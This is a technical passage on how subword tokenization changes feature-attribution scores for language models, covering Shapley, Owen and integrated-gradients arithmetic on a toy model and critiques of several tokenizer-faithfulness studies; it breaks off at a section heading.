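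Dividends also explain the results for removal. Removing a token loses every dividend it belongs to, so adding the removal scores of two pieces double-counts any dividend that involves both, while removing the pieces together counts it once. Unlike with Shapley values, the sum can therefore differ from the whole-word score even when the word doesn't interact with the rest of the text, as in the earlier "smaller of two numbers" function.

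Like the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value averages a token's contribution over all subsets of the other tokens, but it weights every subset equally. *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* gives its formula, in which each of t tokens receives $2^{1-t}$ of their joint dividend. When a two-piece word shares a dividend with r outside tokens, its pieces together receive $2^{-r}$ of it, as does the merged word. Merging one two-piece word therefore never changes its Banzhaf score, which is 0 for "helpful" either way. For a three-piece word, the pieces' shares of a dividend involving all three add up to only three quarters of the merged word's share. Banzhaf scores also lack completeness. In the toy model, the token scores total −1/2, while the output is −1.

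### Why regrouping leaves integrated gradients unchanged

Integrated gradients needs an output for partly present tokens, so the toy model has to be extended. Let n, h and f stand for "not", "help" and "##ful", with each variable running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The multilinear version multiplies each dividend by the variables of the tokens that produce it:

$$F(n,h,f) = hf - 2nhf$$

This gives the right output whenever every variable is 0 or 1. On the straight path from a zero baseline, all three variables equal α. The slope with respect to h is f − 2nf, or α − 2α², and its average along the path is 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6. "##ful" gets the same score, and "not" gets −2/3. These scores equal the token Shapley values because both methods divide each product equally among its variables. Most real models are not multilinear, and for them the two methods generally disagree.

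To score "helpful" as one unit, one adds up the changes in the output that come from all of its tokens along the path. If W is the set of tokens in the word and $x_i(\alpha)$ is the embedding of token i at point α on the path, then:

$$\phi_W = \int_0^1 \sum_{i \in W} \nabla_{x_i} F \cdot \frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha = \sum_{i \in W} \phi_i$$

The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so regrouping changes only the order of addition. "Helpful" gets −1/3 either way. The same holds for the approximate scores that software calculates, if both calculations use the same steps. A user can therefore add token scores to get word scores without running the model again.

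We can check the result by replacing both h and f with a single variable w for the whole word. The function becomes w² − 2nw², and its average slope with respect to w is again −1/3. The merged Shapley value of 0 comes from a different function, w − 2nw. The two functions agree when the word is fully present or fully absent, but they differ in between because hf is 1/4 when both pieces are half present, while w is 1/2 when the whole word is half present.

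The equality depends on keeping the same path and baseline. If "not" stays in the baseline, the path goes from "not" to "not helpful", and each piece of "helpful" gets −1/2. The total of −1 now equals the joint removal score, as completeness guarantees when only the word changes. Restoring whole words one after another also changes the scores. If "helpful" is restored first, it gets 1 and "not" gets −2.

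The equality also requires ordinary addition with signs. The L2 norm and `absmax` rules from the previous section do not preserve it.

Regrouping does not change gradient times input either, for the same reason. In the toy model, the method gives "help" and "##ful" −1 each and "helpful" −2, although removing the word changes the output by only 1. So even when the pieces' scores add up to the whole-word score, that score may not show how the output would change without the word.

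### Choosing between the sum and the merged score

For Shapley values, the choice between summing and merging remains open. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum, because only merging gives true Shapley values for the groups, and it takes less computation. With 50 inputs in five groups, merging reduces the number of subsets by a factor of more than ten trillion. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argue that most methods have no standard way to combine scores, because one token's usefulness may depend on another. With Shapley values, they write, one can instead merge a group of tokens into a single unit that is always either present or absent.

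Kępczyński and Skibski object to both approaches. In their example, A and B together produce one unit of a good, C and D together produce another, and no other pair produces anything. Summing and merging both give a score of 1 to the pair A and B and to the pair A and C. But losing A and C stops all production, while losing A and B stops only half.

They propose the Union Shapley value, which counts a group's share of each dividend once, however many of its members take part. Removing the members one at a time and adding up each one's Shapley value just before it is removed gives the same result. In the toy model, "help" has a value of −1/6 and, once it is removed, "##ful" has a value of 0, so "helpful" gets −1/6. The disadvantage is that this score and the −2/3 for "not" add up to −5/6 instead of −1.

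This objection is strongest when someone is choosing which inputs to group, for instance to find the pair whose removal does the most damage. With split words, the word boundaries in the text already define the groups. A reader who wants to know how much "not" and "helpful" each contribute to the output has good reason to merge "help" and "##ful", since the tokenizer created the boundary between them. The merged score of 0 still needs careful interpretation, because it averages the positive effect of "helpful" without "not" and its negative effect with "not". Interaction indices, which a later section covers, measure such joint effects separately.

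Scores are also comparable only within one grouping, because changing the groups changes the underlying calculation, as Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dimensions of Power*. In the toy model, "not" gets −2/3 with token units and −1 with word units, but the classifier has not become more sensitive to negation.

### Owen values for the pieces of a word

Merging gives a word one score and no scores for its pieces. A developer may want both, for example to see whether a stem or a suffix causes a word's effect. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, gives the pieces scores that add up to the merged word's Shapley value.

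It averages over only the orders where the pieces of each word are next to each other. In the table of six orders, this excludes "help, not, ##ful" and "##ful, not, help". In the remaining four orders, "help" and "##ful" each average 0 and "not" averages −1. The two pieces add up to 0, which is the score of "helpful" as one unit.

For a token i in a word W, in a text of m words, the formula is:

$$\psi_i = \sum_{H}\ \sum_{S \subseteq W \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|H|!\,(m-|H|-1)!}{m!}\;\frac{|S|!\,(|W|-|S|-1)!}{|W|!}\,\big[v(Q_H \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_H \cup S)\big]$$

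H is any set of the other words, $Q_H$ contains all the tokens of the words in H, and S is any set of the other pieces of W. The first fraction is the Shapley weight between words, and the second is the Shapley weight within the word. For "help", H is either empty or contains "not", and S is either empty or contains "##ful". Each of the four combinations has a weight of 1/4, and the changes in output are 0, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.

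The two pieces have equal scores here only because they have the same role in the toy model. If "help" also added 0.2 to the output whenever it was present, its Owen value would be 0.2 and the value for "##ful" would still be 0. Merging the two pieces into one unit would give "helpful" a score of 0.2 without showing which piece was responsible.

Sussek and Heindorf (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, use Owen values to explain models of networks that change over time. Each group is an event, such as one user contacting another, and its members are the event's features, its time and information about its source. They note that the members' Owen values add up to the event's score, while their ordinary Shapley values generally do not. To calculate Owen values, they first find the event's Shapley value with different subsets of its members present, then divide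 that value among the members. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, apply the same idea to nested groups of image pixels.

The drawback of this consistency is that tokens with identical effects can get different scores. Suppose the output is 1 when "not", "help" and "##ful" are all present and 0 otherwise. The three tokens are equally necessary, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The Owen value first divides the output equally between the two words, so "not" gets 1/2 while "help" and "##ful" get 1/4 each. Naudot and colleagues accordingly list symmetry as the only one of the four classical Shapley properties they examine that the Owen value lacks.

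### An experiment with 49, ten and five units

Grouping can greatly change results for real models. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) studies language models that stand in for customers in market research. In an experiment in the paper's November 2026 version, Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with downloadable weights, had to choose between two flights from Chicago to Atlanta by answering "A" or "B". Each flight cost $200 or $350 and took two or five hours, which gave 16 prompts.

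Mohammadi explained the log-odds of answering "A", which is the logarithm of the probability of "A" divided by that of "B". He calculated Shapley values for the parts of each prompt, with an underscore in place of each missing word. He then added the absolute values of the scores for the two prices and two travel times and divided by the same total for the whole prompt. This gave the share of the credit that went to the facts about the flights, and he repeated the calculation with larger units:

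| Units | Number of units | Median share | Middle half of the 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word separate | 49 | 19.1% | 14.6–24.5% |
| Ten spans | 10 | 40.8% | 35.8–44.1% |
| Four values and one unit for all other text | 5 | 64.7% | 53.9–71.9% |

The 49 units include line breaks and some punctuation marks, and each price or travel time, such as "5 hours", is one unit. In all 16 prompts, the share was higher with either larger grouping than with separate words. The model and prompts stayed the same, so a report that the flight details received "a fifth" or "two thirds" of the credit would mean little without the list of units.

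Mohammadi gives several reasons for the rise from 19.1% to 40.8%. Part of the rise comes from counting the credit of surrounding words as credit for the flight details. With ten spans, the span for a price also contains the words around it, as in "costs $200,", and the span for a travel time includes "with a total travel time of".

Cancellation also affects the share because the share uses absolute values. Two separate words with scores of 0.5 and −0.4 add 0.9 to the total, but a single unit containing both has a score of 0.1 if their effects are additive. Pooling all the text outside the four values into one unit allows much more of this cancellation, which makes the rest of the prompt look less important.

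The last reason is that grouping changes how joint effects are divided, as in the toy model. Suppose a price produces a dividend together with ten other words. The price gets 1/11 of it when every word is a separate unit, but half when the ten other words are pooled into one unit. The five-unit version keeps each price and travel time separate from its surrounding words, so its higher share has to come from cancellation and from this new division of joint effects.

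How to interpret the percentages also depends on the number of units. If every unit had a score of the same size, the four values would get 8.2% of the credit among 49 units, as Mohammadi points out. By the same arithmetic, the four spans with flight details would get 40% among ten units, and the four values would get 80% among five. The measured share is more than twice this equal share with 49 units, about the same with ten, and lower with five. The rise in the percentage therefore does not mean that a typical price or travel time became more important relative to the other units.

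Larger units can lower an attribute's share of the credit. In an appendix, Mohammadi constructs a case with an attribute a and two other words, b and c. The dividends are 1 for a alone, −1/3 for b alone and −1 for all three together. The Shapley values are 2/3 for a, −2/3 for b and −1/3 for c, so a holds 2/5 of the credit by absolute value. Pooling b and c into one unit raises a's part of the negative joint dividend from a third to a half, which lowers its score to 1/2. The pooled unit scores −5/6, so a's share drops to 3/8. Because b and c both have negative scores, pooling them produces no cancellation to offset the drop.

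Mohammadi shows that the direction in which pooling the other words changes the attributes' share of the total absolute score is certain only when the attributes and the other words have no joint effects. In that case, pooling leaves the attribute scores unchanged and cannot increase the absolute score of the other words, so the attributes' share cannot fall.

With the same 49 units, the median share stayed between 16.4% and 24.6% when he replaced the underscore with an empty string or random tokens, or measured the answer on a different scale. In this experiment, the choice of units mattered much more than the choice of filler. However, he tested only one model and one type of question, and the units were words and groups of words rather than subwords. It is still unknown how much merging subwords alone would change the results.

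A researcher can separate some of these causes with little extra work by adding the signed word scores within each span before taking absolute values. This shows the effects of cancellation and of including the surrounding words. Apart from sampling error, any remaining difference from the merged-span scores comes from the new division of joint effects. The 49-unit scores contain sampling error because Mohammadi estimated them from 1,000 random orders per prompt, but the ten-unit and five-unit scores are exact.

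### When masking leaves part of a word

Removing one piece of a word can give the text an unintended meaning. In the toy model, "help" and "##ful" have no effect on their own, but the pieces of real words often do. The remaining piece may reveal the missing one, form a different word, or make no sense.

If the model can recognise a word from the piece that remains, removing pieces one at a time gives scores that are too low. Suppose a classifier recognises "unconvincing" from either half, so that the output is 1 with one half or both and 0 with neither. Removing either half alone doesn't change the output, so the two removal scores add up to 0, although removing both halves together gives a score of 1. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe the same problem for any two inputs when either one is enough. Shapley values give each half 1/2, so they correctly add up to 1.

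When removing one piece of a word leaves a different word, the pieces' removal scores can add up to too much. In "unfunny", masking "un" leaves "funny", which has the opposite meaning. Suppose a model's "negative review" output is 1 for "unfunny", −1 for "funny", and 0 for "un" alone or for no word. Removing "un" then gives a score of 2, and removing "funny" gives 1. Their sum is 3, but removing the whole word changes the output by only 1. The score of 2 measures the difference between "unfunny" and "funny", which is useful for studying the prefix but not for measuring how much the whole word contributes.

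Other fragments have no clear meaning. A model's training data may rarely or never have included "##ful" after a padding token, so its output for such a text may reveal little about how it handles "helpful". The original BERT was trained on some partly masked words, because its training masked individual tokens at random. There is much less reason to expect a model trained only to continue ordinary text to handle them sensibly.

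Computing Shapley values for tokens involves many of these partial words. In a random order, any other token has a one-in-three chance of falling between the two pieces of a given word. A third of the changes that the method averages for "not", for example, therefore come from texts in which "helpful" is half masked. For a word with four pieces, the chance that only some of them are present is three fifths. Owen values reduce the problem because, when the method scores a piece, all other words are either complete or absent. Only the word containing that piece can be partly masked, and merging its pieces prevents this too.

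Masking whole words still produces unnatural text. Mohammadi notes that a model can infer missing information from the remaining words, and that a prompt with many masked words is unfamiliar to it. In a test of another model, Muse Glimmer, on one flight prompt, removing any single price or travel time from the complete prompt changed the log-odds by 1.50 to 2.31. The Shapley values of the same four items ranged from 0.03 to 0.37 in absolute value. Shapley values also average over prompts that are mostly underscores, where a single price is little help in judging which flight is better.

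Before relying on scores for the pieces of an important word, a user can mask each piece separately, then the whole word, and compare each output with the output for the intact text. If masking one piece barely changes the output but masking the word does, the model can probably infer the word from the remaining piece. If masking one piece has nearly the same effect as masking the whole word, the model probably needs that piece to recognise the word. If masking one piece has a larger effect than masking the whole word, the remaining piece may have a meaning of its own, as "funny" does.

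## How the choice of tokenizer changes an explanation

Two models can give the same answer for the same sentence and still produce different word scores because their tokenizers split the sentence differently. The tokenizer determines how many units the attribution is divided among and which pieces the model receives as input, and it affects how much text a faithfulness test deletes. Most published comparisons do not separate these three effects.

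### Units, pieces and deletions

The number of units can change attribution scores even when the model's response to the full text stays the same. In the earlier toy model, splitting "helpful" into two and then four pieces lowered its Shapley score from 0 to −1/3 and then −3/5. Integrated gradients also depends on the tokenizer. Regrouping finished token scores leaves its word scores unchanged, but only for a fixed model and set of tokens. A tokenizer that keeps "helpful" whole gives the method a different function to integrate, and the word's score in the multilinear version of the toy model is then 0 instead of −1/3.

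The way text is split into tokens also affects what the model computes. If the output is text, the split can even change the quantity that the explanation is supposed to divide. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of including a subword in the vocabulary by comparing the last subwords included with the first ones left out. BPE and WordPiece add subwords one at a time until they reach a preset vocabulary size, so these two groups closely resemble each other. In models with 850 million parameters, the same characters received about 2.7 times the probability when they formed one token instead of two. In a small model, the factor reached 17.

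If F is a log-probability, scores that satisfy completeness sum to the difference between F on the input and F on the baseline. This total stays the same if the choice of tokenizer raises F equally on both, and changes otherwise. Lesci and colleagues averaged over contexts, so we cannot tell from their estimates which case is more common.

The tokenizer can also change an explanation's score on a deletion test. A ten-word Spanish review that includes "desagradable" ("unpleasant") is ten tokens for a Spanish BERT that keeps every word whole, and 12 for mBERT if it splits only that word, into three pieces. A test that deletes the top 20% of tokens removes two tokens in both models, rounding 2.4 down. In the Spanish model, these can be "desagradable" and one other word. In mBERT, they can be two pieces of "desagradable", and the third piece may still reveal the word. The mBERT explanation would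 then get a lower comprehensiveness score even if both explanations ranked the words in the same order.

### How models assemble words from pieces

A language model keeps an internal state, a list of numbers, for every token position, and each layer updates these states. Attention moves information between positions, and feed-forward layers then transform the state at each position separately. Researchers can examine these states to find where the model combines the pieces of a word.

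In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that the tokenizer keeps whole, such as "cats", and split them into two to five pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer of four models with six to eight billion parameters, they checked which vocabulary item had the embedding closest to the hidden state at the last piece. In Llama 2, the closest item was the original word in more than 80% of cases at layer 15, and in at least one layer for 93.2% of words. For misspelled words, it was the correct word about 40% of the time at the model's best layer.

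A word that the tokenizer normally splits has no embedding of its own to compare with the hidden state, so Kaplan and colleagues put the state at the word's last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. Llama 2 wrote out the full word 64% of the time when given states from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6% of the words, it could not do so with the state from any layer.

Another experiment tested whether the model was recognising words or just familiar sequences of pieces. A simple classifier used the model's state to distinguish real words from nonsense made by shuffling pieces. It reached 89% accuracy from the state at the last piece, but only 61% from the state at the piece before it, so the difference between real words and nonsense appears mainly once the word is complete.

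Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how Llama 2 reconstructs split words. They took thousands of pairs in which the model reconstructed one word well and the other badly, and copied parts of the successful run into the other. Pairs such as "po|or" and "err|or" share their last piece, so any difference has to come from the first. For these, copying the attention output at the last position in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) closed 53% of the gap between the runs on average. Pairs such as "fo|lder" and "fo|od" share their first piece. For these, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%.

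Attention therefore carries a signal from the earlier piece to the last piece, and the feed-forward layer combines the two. Busigin and Pinter found the same two-part process in twelve models from eight families, though some took up to ten layers to complete it. In longer words, the signal travelled through the middle pieces.

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) describes a related sign that models assemble tokens into larger units. At the last token of a split word or a multi-word name, information about the preceding tokens fades in the early layers. These units are not always words, since the sequences with high scores for this effect include "reticulum" and "hydroxyl" but also the phrase "all that apply" and fragments of program code.

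These experiments locate the word in an internal state, while an input score measures how the output depends on a token's embedding. The findings therefore don't imply that the last piece of a word should get all the credit. Suppose a model multiplies the inputs from two pieces in an early layer, stores the product at the last position and returns it as the output. With both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives each input token 1/2. If we apply the same method to the states after the multiplication, the last position gets 1 and the first gets 0, even though the first piece supplied one of the two factors.

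Attention weights from a late layer resemble the second calculation, because they apply to positions whose states already contain information from other tokens. A low weight on the first piece of a word therefore doesn't show that the piece was unimportant.

Word assembly supports giving readers one score for the whole word. If the model combines the pieces in a step that needs all of them, their effect is largely joint, and the split between "un" and "funny" depends heavily on the attribution method. The support is weaker for words that the model may never assemble, including some of the 22.6% in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues. Finding a word in an internal state also doesn't prove that the model used it for the output. BERT may assemble words at positions other than the last piece, because every position can draw on the text on both sides, while a model that reads from left to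 right has no access to the whole word until its last piece.

### Multilingual models and their single-language counterparts

In 2024, Zhao and Aletras published the most direct study of how tokenizers relate to faithfulness. They compared mBERT with a single-language BERT, and XLM-R with a single-language RoBERTa, on three tasks each in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. The five attribution methods were attention, attention multiplied by its gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input. They divided every result by the result for random attribution scores, so values above 1 are better than random.

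The two model families gave opposite results. Averaged over the five methods, comprehensiveness was lower for XLM-R than for the single-language RoBERTa in every language, with the largest gap in French (1.055 against 1.510). For mBERT it was higher than for the single-language BERT in every language except Hindi. Zhao and Aletras then compared these gaps with the gaps in fertility, leaving out Hindi and Chinese. The values below are those of the multilingual model minus those of the single-language model:

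| Models | Language | Fertility gap | Comprehensiveness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT and BERT | English | 0.064 | 0.079 |
| mBERT and BERT | Spanish | 0.086 | 0.168 |
| mBERT and BERT | French | 0.005 | 0.202 |
| XLM-R and RoBERTa | English | 0.195 | −0.250 |
| XLM-R and RoBERTa | Spanish | 0.119 | −0.099 |
| XLM-R and RoBERTa | French | 0.186 | −0.434 |

The correlation between the last two columns is −0.91, so explanations did relatively worse for the multilingual model where it split words more than its counterpart.

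This table swaps the paper's "BERT" and "RoBERTa" labels, which appear to be reversed. The paper also reverses its finding in one sentence, which says that explanations are more faithful for the multilingual model when the fertility gap exceeds 0.1. Some of the XLM-R values seem to come from XLM-R large instead of the standard version. The English sufficiency gap beside them is −0.300, which the paper elsewhere reports for XLM-R large, while the standard version has −0.143. Replacing the three comprehensiveness gaps with the appendix's standard-version values changes the correlation to −0.94, so this mix-up does not produce the result.

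A more serious weakness is that there are only six points, in two clusters. The three BERT pairs have small fertility gaps and favour the multilingual model, while the three RoBERTa pairs have larger fertility gaps and favour the single-language model. The clusters also differ in training data, tokenizer algorithm and model size, any of which could produce the same correlation. French BERT is a particular problem for the tokenizer explanation because its fertility is almost identical to mBERT's, yet it has the largest comprehensiveness gap of the three BERT pairs.

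Model size alone had some effect. XLM-R large has the same tokenizer as the standard version, but its average sufficiency gap to the single-language models was −0.186 instead of −0.100. The comprehensiveness gap hardly changed.

#### Giving XLM-R a French tokenizer

Zhao and Aletras also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the tokenizer. They replaced XLM-R's tokenizer with the one from the French RoBERTa and fine-tuned the model on the French tasks. The comprehensiveness results were as follows, with the last column calculated from the other three:

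| Method | French RoBERTa | XLM-R | XLM-R with French tokenizer | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.573 | 1.087 | 1.394 | 63% |
| Attention × gradient | 1.567 | 1.085 | 1.401 | 66% |
| Gradient × input | 1.267 | 1.035 | 1.266 | nearly 100% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.667 | 1.069 | 1.435 | 61% |
| DeepLift | 1.476 | 1.001 | 1.353 | 74% |

This is much stronger evidence than the correlation, because most of XLM-R's other parameters started from the same values. All five methods moved more than half the distance towards the French model. But the swap also gave XLM-R new embeddings for the French tokens it lacked, built from the embeddings of tokens the two vocabularies shared. Part of the improvement could come from these embeddings. The experiment covered only French, the language in which Zhao and Aletras had found the largest gap.

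The swap also changes the units, the model's computation and the deletion test at once. Some of their other results suggest that the deletion test accounts for much of the effect. They repeated the comparisons with "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which disturb every token in proportion to its score instead of deleting a fixed share. The large gaps disappeared. Averaged over methods and tasks, no difference between a multilingual model and its counterpart exceeded 0.051. In the French experiment, integrated gradients had a soft comprehensiveness of 1.102 for the French RoBERTa, 1.101 for XLM-R and 1.100 for XLM-R with the French tokenizer.

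The size of the gap also depended on how much text the test kept. For Spanish, mBERT's explanations scored 0.236 higher on sufficiency than the Spanish BERT's when the test kept 10% of the tokens, but only 0.027 higher when it kept 50%. If one model's explanations were better in general, we would expect a more stable advantage. However, the soft tests may be poor at detecting differences. In Chinese and Hindi, most of their results were close to 1, so they hardly distinguished the attribution methods from random scores.

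Deleting the same number of whole words for both models would help to settle the question. If the gap between XLM-R and the French RoBERTa remained, deleting unequal numbers of tokens could not be its main cause.

Zhao and Aletras also noticed that explanations of multilingual models selected more pronouns, prepositions and articles, while those of single-language models selected more nouns and adjectives. They suspect this is because single-language models have more specialised knowledge of the language. Word splitting could also contribute to the difference. Articles and prepositions are common enough to stay whole, but mBERT splits the Spanish "defectos" ("defects") into `def`, `##ecto` and `##s`. If each piece gets a third of the word's score, an unimportant article can outrank all three. Adding the pieces' scores together before ranking would show how many of these function words are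 still selected.

### Heavy splitting in Hindi and Chinese

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found that GPT-2's explanations were more faithful in Hindi than in French, although its tokenizer splits Hindi much more finely. This suggests that splitting words is not the main cause of unfaithful explanations. Compared with English, the tokenizer produces 8.1 times as many tokens per character in Hindi and 1.8 times as many in French. *ICE* kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how often they preserved the prediction better than an equally large random set, so 50% is chance level. In Hindi, the highest-scoring tokens did better than the random set 65.4% of the time with attention scores and about 66% with gradients. In French, the figures were 15.8% and 14.8%.

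The paper's main text compares the gradient result for Hindi with the attention result for French, but the contrast is almost the same when both figures come from one method. The attention results for four models show how little the win rates follow token counts. Each cell gives the number of tokens per character relative to English, then the win rate:

| Model | French | German | Hindi | Chinese |
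|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.8×, 15.8% | 2.0×, 49.1% | 8.1×, 65.4% | 10.7×, 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.3×, 80.8% | 1.4×, 39.1% | 2.5×, 44.6% | 4.2×, 49.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.3×, 44.9% | 1.4×, 49.0% | 2.5×, 53.7% | 4.2×, 58.3% |
| Mistral | 1.4×, 53.5% | 1.5×, 65.6% | 5.0×, 53.1% | 5.7×, 60.2% |

For Llama 3.2, the win rate rises with every increase in the number of tokens, and it does not decline steadily for any of the four models.

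The French result for GPT-2 is uncertain. In a separate analysis that varies the share of tokens kept, the paper reports higher win rates, 49.0% for attention and 49.6% for gradients, at what appears to be the same 20% setting, and does not explain the difference. If the higher figures are right, GPT-2's French explanations are about as good as random ones, not far worse. The Hindi result is unaffected by this discrepancy and is the stronger evidence against a simple link between splitting and faithfulness.

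Each language also had its own dataset, with different texts and labels. To check how much this mattered, Basu and Chakraborty translated 200 English film reviews into French and German. GPT-2's win rate rose from 15.8% to 37.6% in French and fell from 52.4% to 34.1% in German, which reversed the order of the two languages. The dataset thus had a large effect even with the same model, tokenizer and language.

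Comparing an explanation with random tokens can mislead when words are split into many pieces. GPT-2's tokenizer works on bytes, and a Hindi character takes three bytes. A random fifth of the tokens in a Hindi sentence will rarely contain a complete word, so it may be easier to beat than a random fifth of an English sentence. This could raise the Hindi win rate without making the explanation more informative. Sampling whole words for both the explanation and the random sets would remove that advantage.

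Basu and Chakraborty conclude that tokenization is one of several factors that affect faithfulness, along with the model, the language, its word structure and how the test removes text. This is compatible with the French tokenizer experiment, because the choice of tokenizer can change faithfulness a great deal for one model and task without predicting which languages will have faithful explanations.

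### Scoring Turkish morphemes

In some languages, the whole word is too large a unit for certain questions. The Turkish word "gelemedim" means "I could not come", and a reader may want to know whether a classifier responded to the inability or to the verb "come". The natural units here are morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning. *Beyond the Token* (Yağız and Horasan, 2026) proposes MAFEX, a method that turns token scores into morpheme scores.

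MAFEX runs a Turkish word analyser to find the morphemes, then matches tokens to them by their positions in the text. It records the matches in a matrix A with a row for each morpheme and a column for each token. An entry is 1 if the token belongs to the morpheme and 0 otherwise, and each column contains exactly one 1. Multiplying this matrix by the token scores adds up the scores within each morpheme:

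$$\phi_{\text{morph}} = A\,\phi_{\text{tok}}$$

Suppose that the tokens "gel", "e", "me" and "dim" have scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.10, and that the analyser treats "eme" as one unit:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.30\\0.20\\0.25\\0.10\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.30\\0.45\\0.10\end{pmatrix}$$

The highest score moves from "gel" ("come") to "eme", which expresses inability. This method applies the sum rule for words to smaller groups and preserves completeness for the same reason, as Yağız and Horasan prove.

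MAFEX then adds a removal term. It replaces all the tokens of a morpheme with padding, records the change in the output, and combines the two scores with weights of 0.7 and 0.3:

$$S_k = 0.7\,\phi_{\text{morph},k} + 0.3\,\big[F(x)-F(x \text{ without morpheme } k)\big]$$

The proof of completeness does not cover this last step. If removing the three morphemes in the example changes the output by 0.20, 0.50 and 0, the final scores are 0.27, 0.465 and 0.07. These total 0.805, while the token scores total 0.85. Anyone who needs the two totals to match should use the matrix alone.

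Each Turkish test example was annotated with the morpheme most responsible for the expected prediction, such as a negative suffix in a negative sentence. MAFEX gave that morpheme the highest score in 91.25% of cases on average over four models, compared with 13.75% for token-level integrated gradients.

These percentages come from only 20 examples. MAFEX found the annotated morpheme in 17 to 19 of them, depending on the model. As a control, Yağız and Horasan added up the token scores in random groups of similar sizes, which gave the correct answer in 11 of the 20 examples (55%). Most of the 77.5-point advantage over integrated gradients therefore remains when the groups have no linguistic meaning. The advantage over random groups is 36.25 points, but this is uncertain too. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99% for 18 correct answers out of 20, and from about 32% to 77% for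 11 out of 20.

The results for integrated gradients are suspiciously low. Yağız and Horasan estimate that picking a morpheme at random would succeed 25% to 50% of the time, because each example has two to four morphemes. Integrated gradients scored 0% on two of the models. For one of these models, Yağız and Horasan explain that the gradients went to special tokens, which can never match the annotated morpheme. A fairer baseline would exclude special tokens and add up the integrated gradients within each morpheme, without the removal term. They discuss using gradients or removal alone but give no accuracy figures for either, so we do not know how much of the improvement comes from the morphemes.

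The test also measures plausibility more than faithfulness. A person can say which suffix makes a sentence negative, but the classifier may have relied on something else, and an explanation that correctly showed this would score lower.

#### When one token covers two morphemes

Adding token scores can give a score for a larger unit, but it cannot divide one token's score among its parts. In their main example, Yağız and Horasan split a Turkish word meaning "reportedly, he will not be able to do it" into `yap`, `##ama`, `##yacak` and `##mış`, and assign `##ama` to the negative morpheme "-ma". But "ama" expresses both the negation and the ability that it negates, and one score cannot show how much each contributes, just as it cannot for the two words in a single "New York" token. Since each token in this example goes to a different morpheme, the matrix changes none of the scores, and the negative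 piece already has the highest score in the token-level explanation.

The same thing happens with tokenizers that follow Turkish word structure fairly well. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* gives the split of "ayrıldık" ("we left") into `ayrıl` and `##dık` as an example of good alignment. But its list of word analyses divides the same ending in another verb into "dı", which marks the past tense, and "k", which means "we".

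Tokenizers also split English words in ways that leave a prefix without its own token. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, examined over 2,000 English words with negative prefixes or suffixes. Even the best tokenizers kept the affix as a separate token in only about 75% of them. RoBERTa's tokenizer splits "anticlinal" into "antic", "l" and "inal", so no combination of token scores gives a score for "anti". Yet the smaller models they fine-tuned recognised negated words with more than 93% accuracy, so the lack of a separate token is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand a prefix.

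A user can measure the effect of a prefix such as "un-" by comparing the model's output for "unintended" with its output for "intended", however the tokenizer splits either word. This comparison measures the effect of replacing a word with its opposite, so the result should not be included in a list of scores that add up to the output.

### One model, several segmentations

The tokenizer's effect is hard to isolate by comparing different models. Instead, one model can be given the same text split into tokens in several ways. For example, if the vocabulary contains "cat" and each of its letters, the model can receive the word as one token or as three, even though the tokenizer would always choose the same split.

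Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested whether models can cope with such input. They gave three instruction-tuned models questions from 20 benchmarks, either with randomly chosen finer splits or with every character separate. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept on average:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
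| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Performance generally fell as the tokens became smaller, but some tasks benefited from a different split. Grouping the digits of large numbers in threes from the right instead of the left raised Llama's accuracy in addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%. Models without instruction tuning often produced misspelled nonsense when their input was split into single characters, although some of their answers still addressed the question.

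Such results measure performance, and similar performance does not guarantee similar attribution scores. No published study appears to have measured how the scores change when one model is given the same text split into tokens in different ways.

The position of a split within a word can strongly affect a model's predictions. Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" in two ways and gave both versions to Llama 2. After "ad|vanced", its predictions for the next token were almost the same as after the intact word. After "advance|d", it predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because it processed the "d" as the start of a new word. The two outputs should have different explanations, because the model processed the text incorrectly in the second case.

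An experiment on how segmentation affects attribution would have to begin with texts for which the model's output stays nearly the same in every segmentation. Researchers could then score the words in each version in two ways. Adding up the Shapley values of each word's tokens would show the total change in word scores. Masking all of a word's tokens together would keep the number of units constant, so any remaining change, apart from sampling error, would come from how the model processes the tokens. Shapley values also depend on the model's outputs for partly masked texts, which may differ even when the outputs for the full text match.

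The result would apply most directly to unusual input, since these splits are rare in training data. Swapping the tokenizer and fine-tuning the model, as Zhao and Aletras did, avoids this problem but also changes the model. Agreement between the two kinds of experiment would be more convincing than either alone.

### More tokens require more queries

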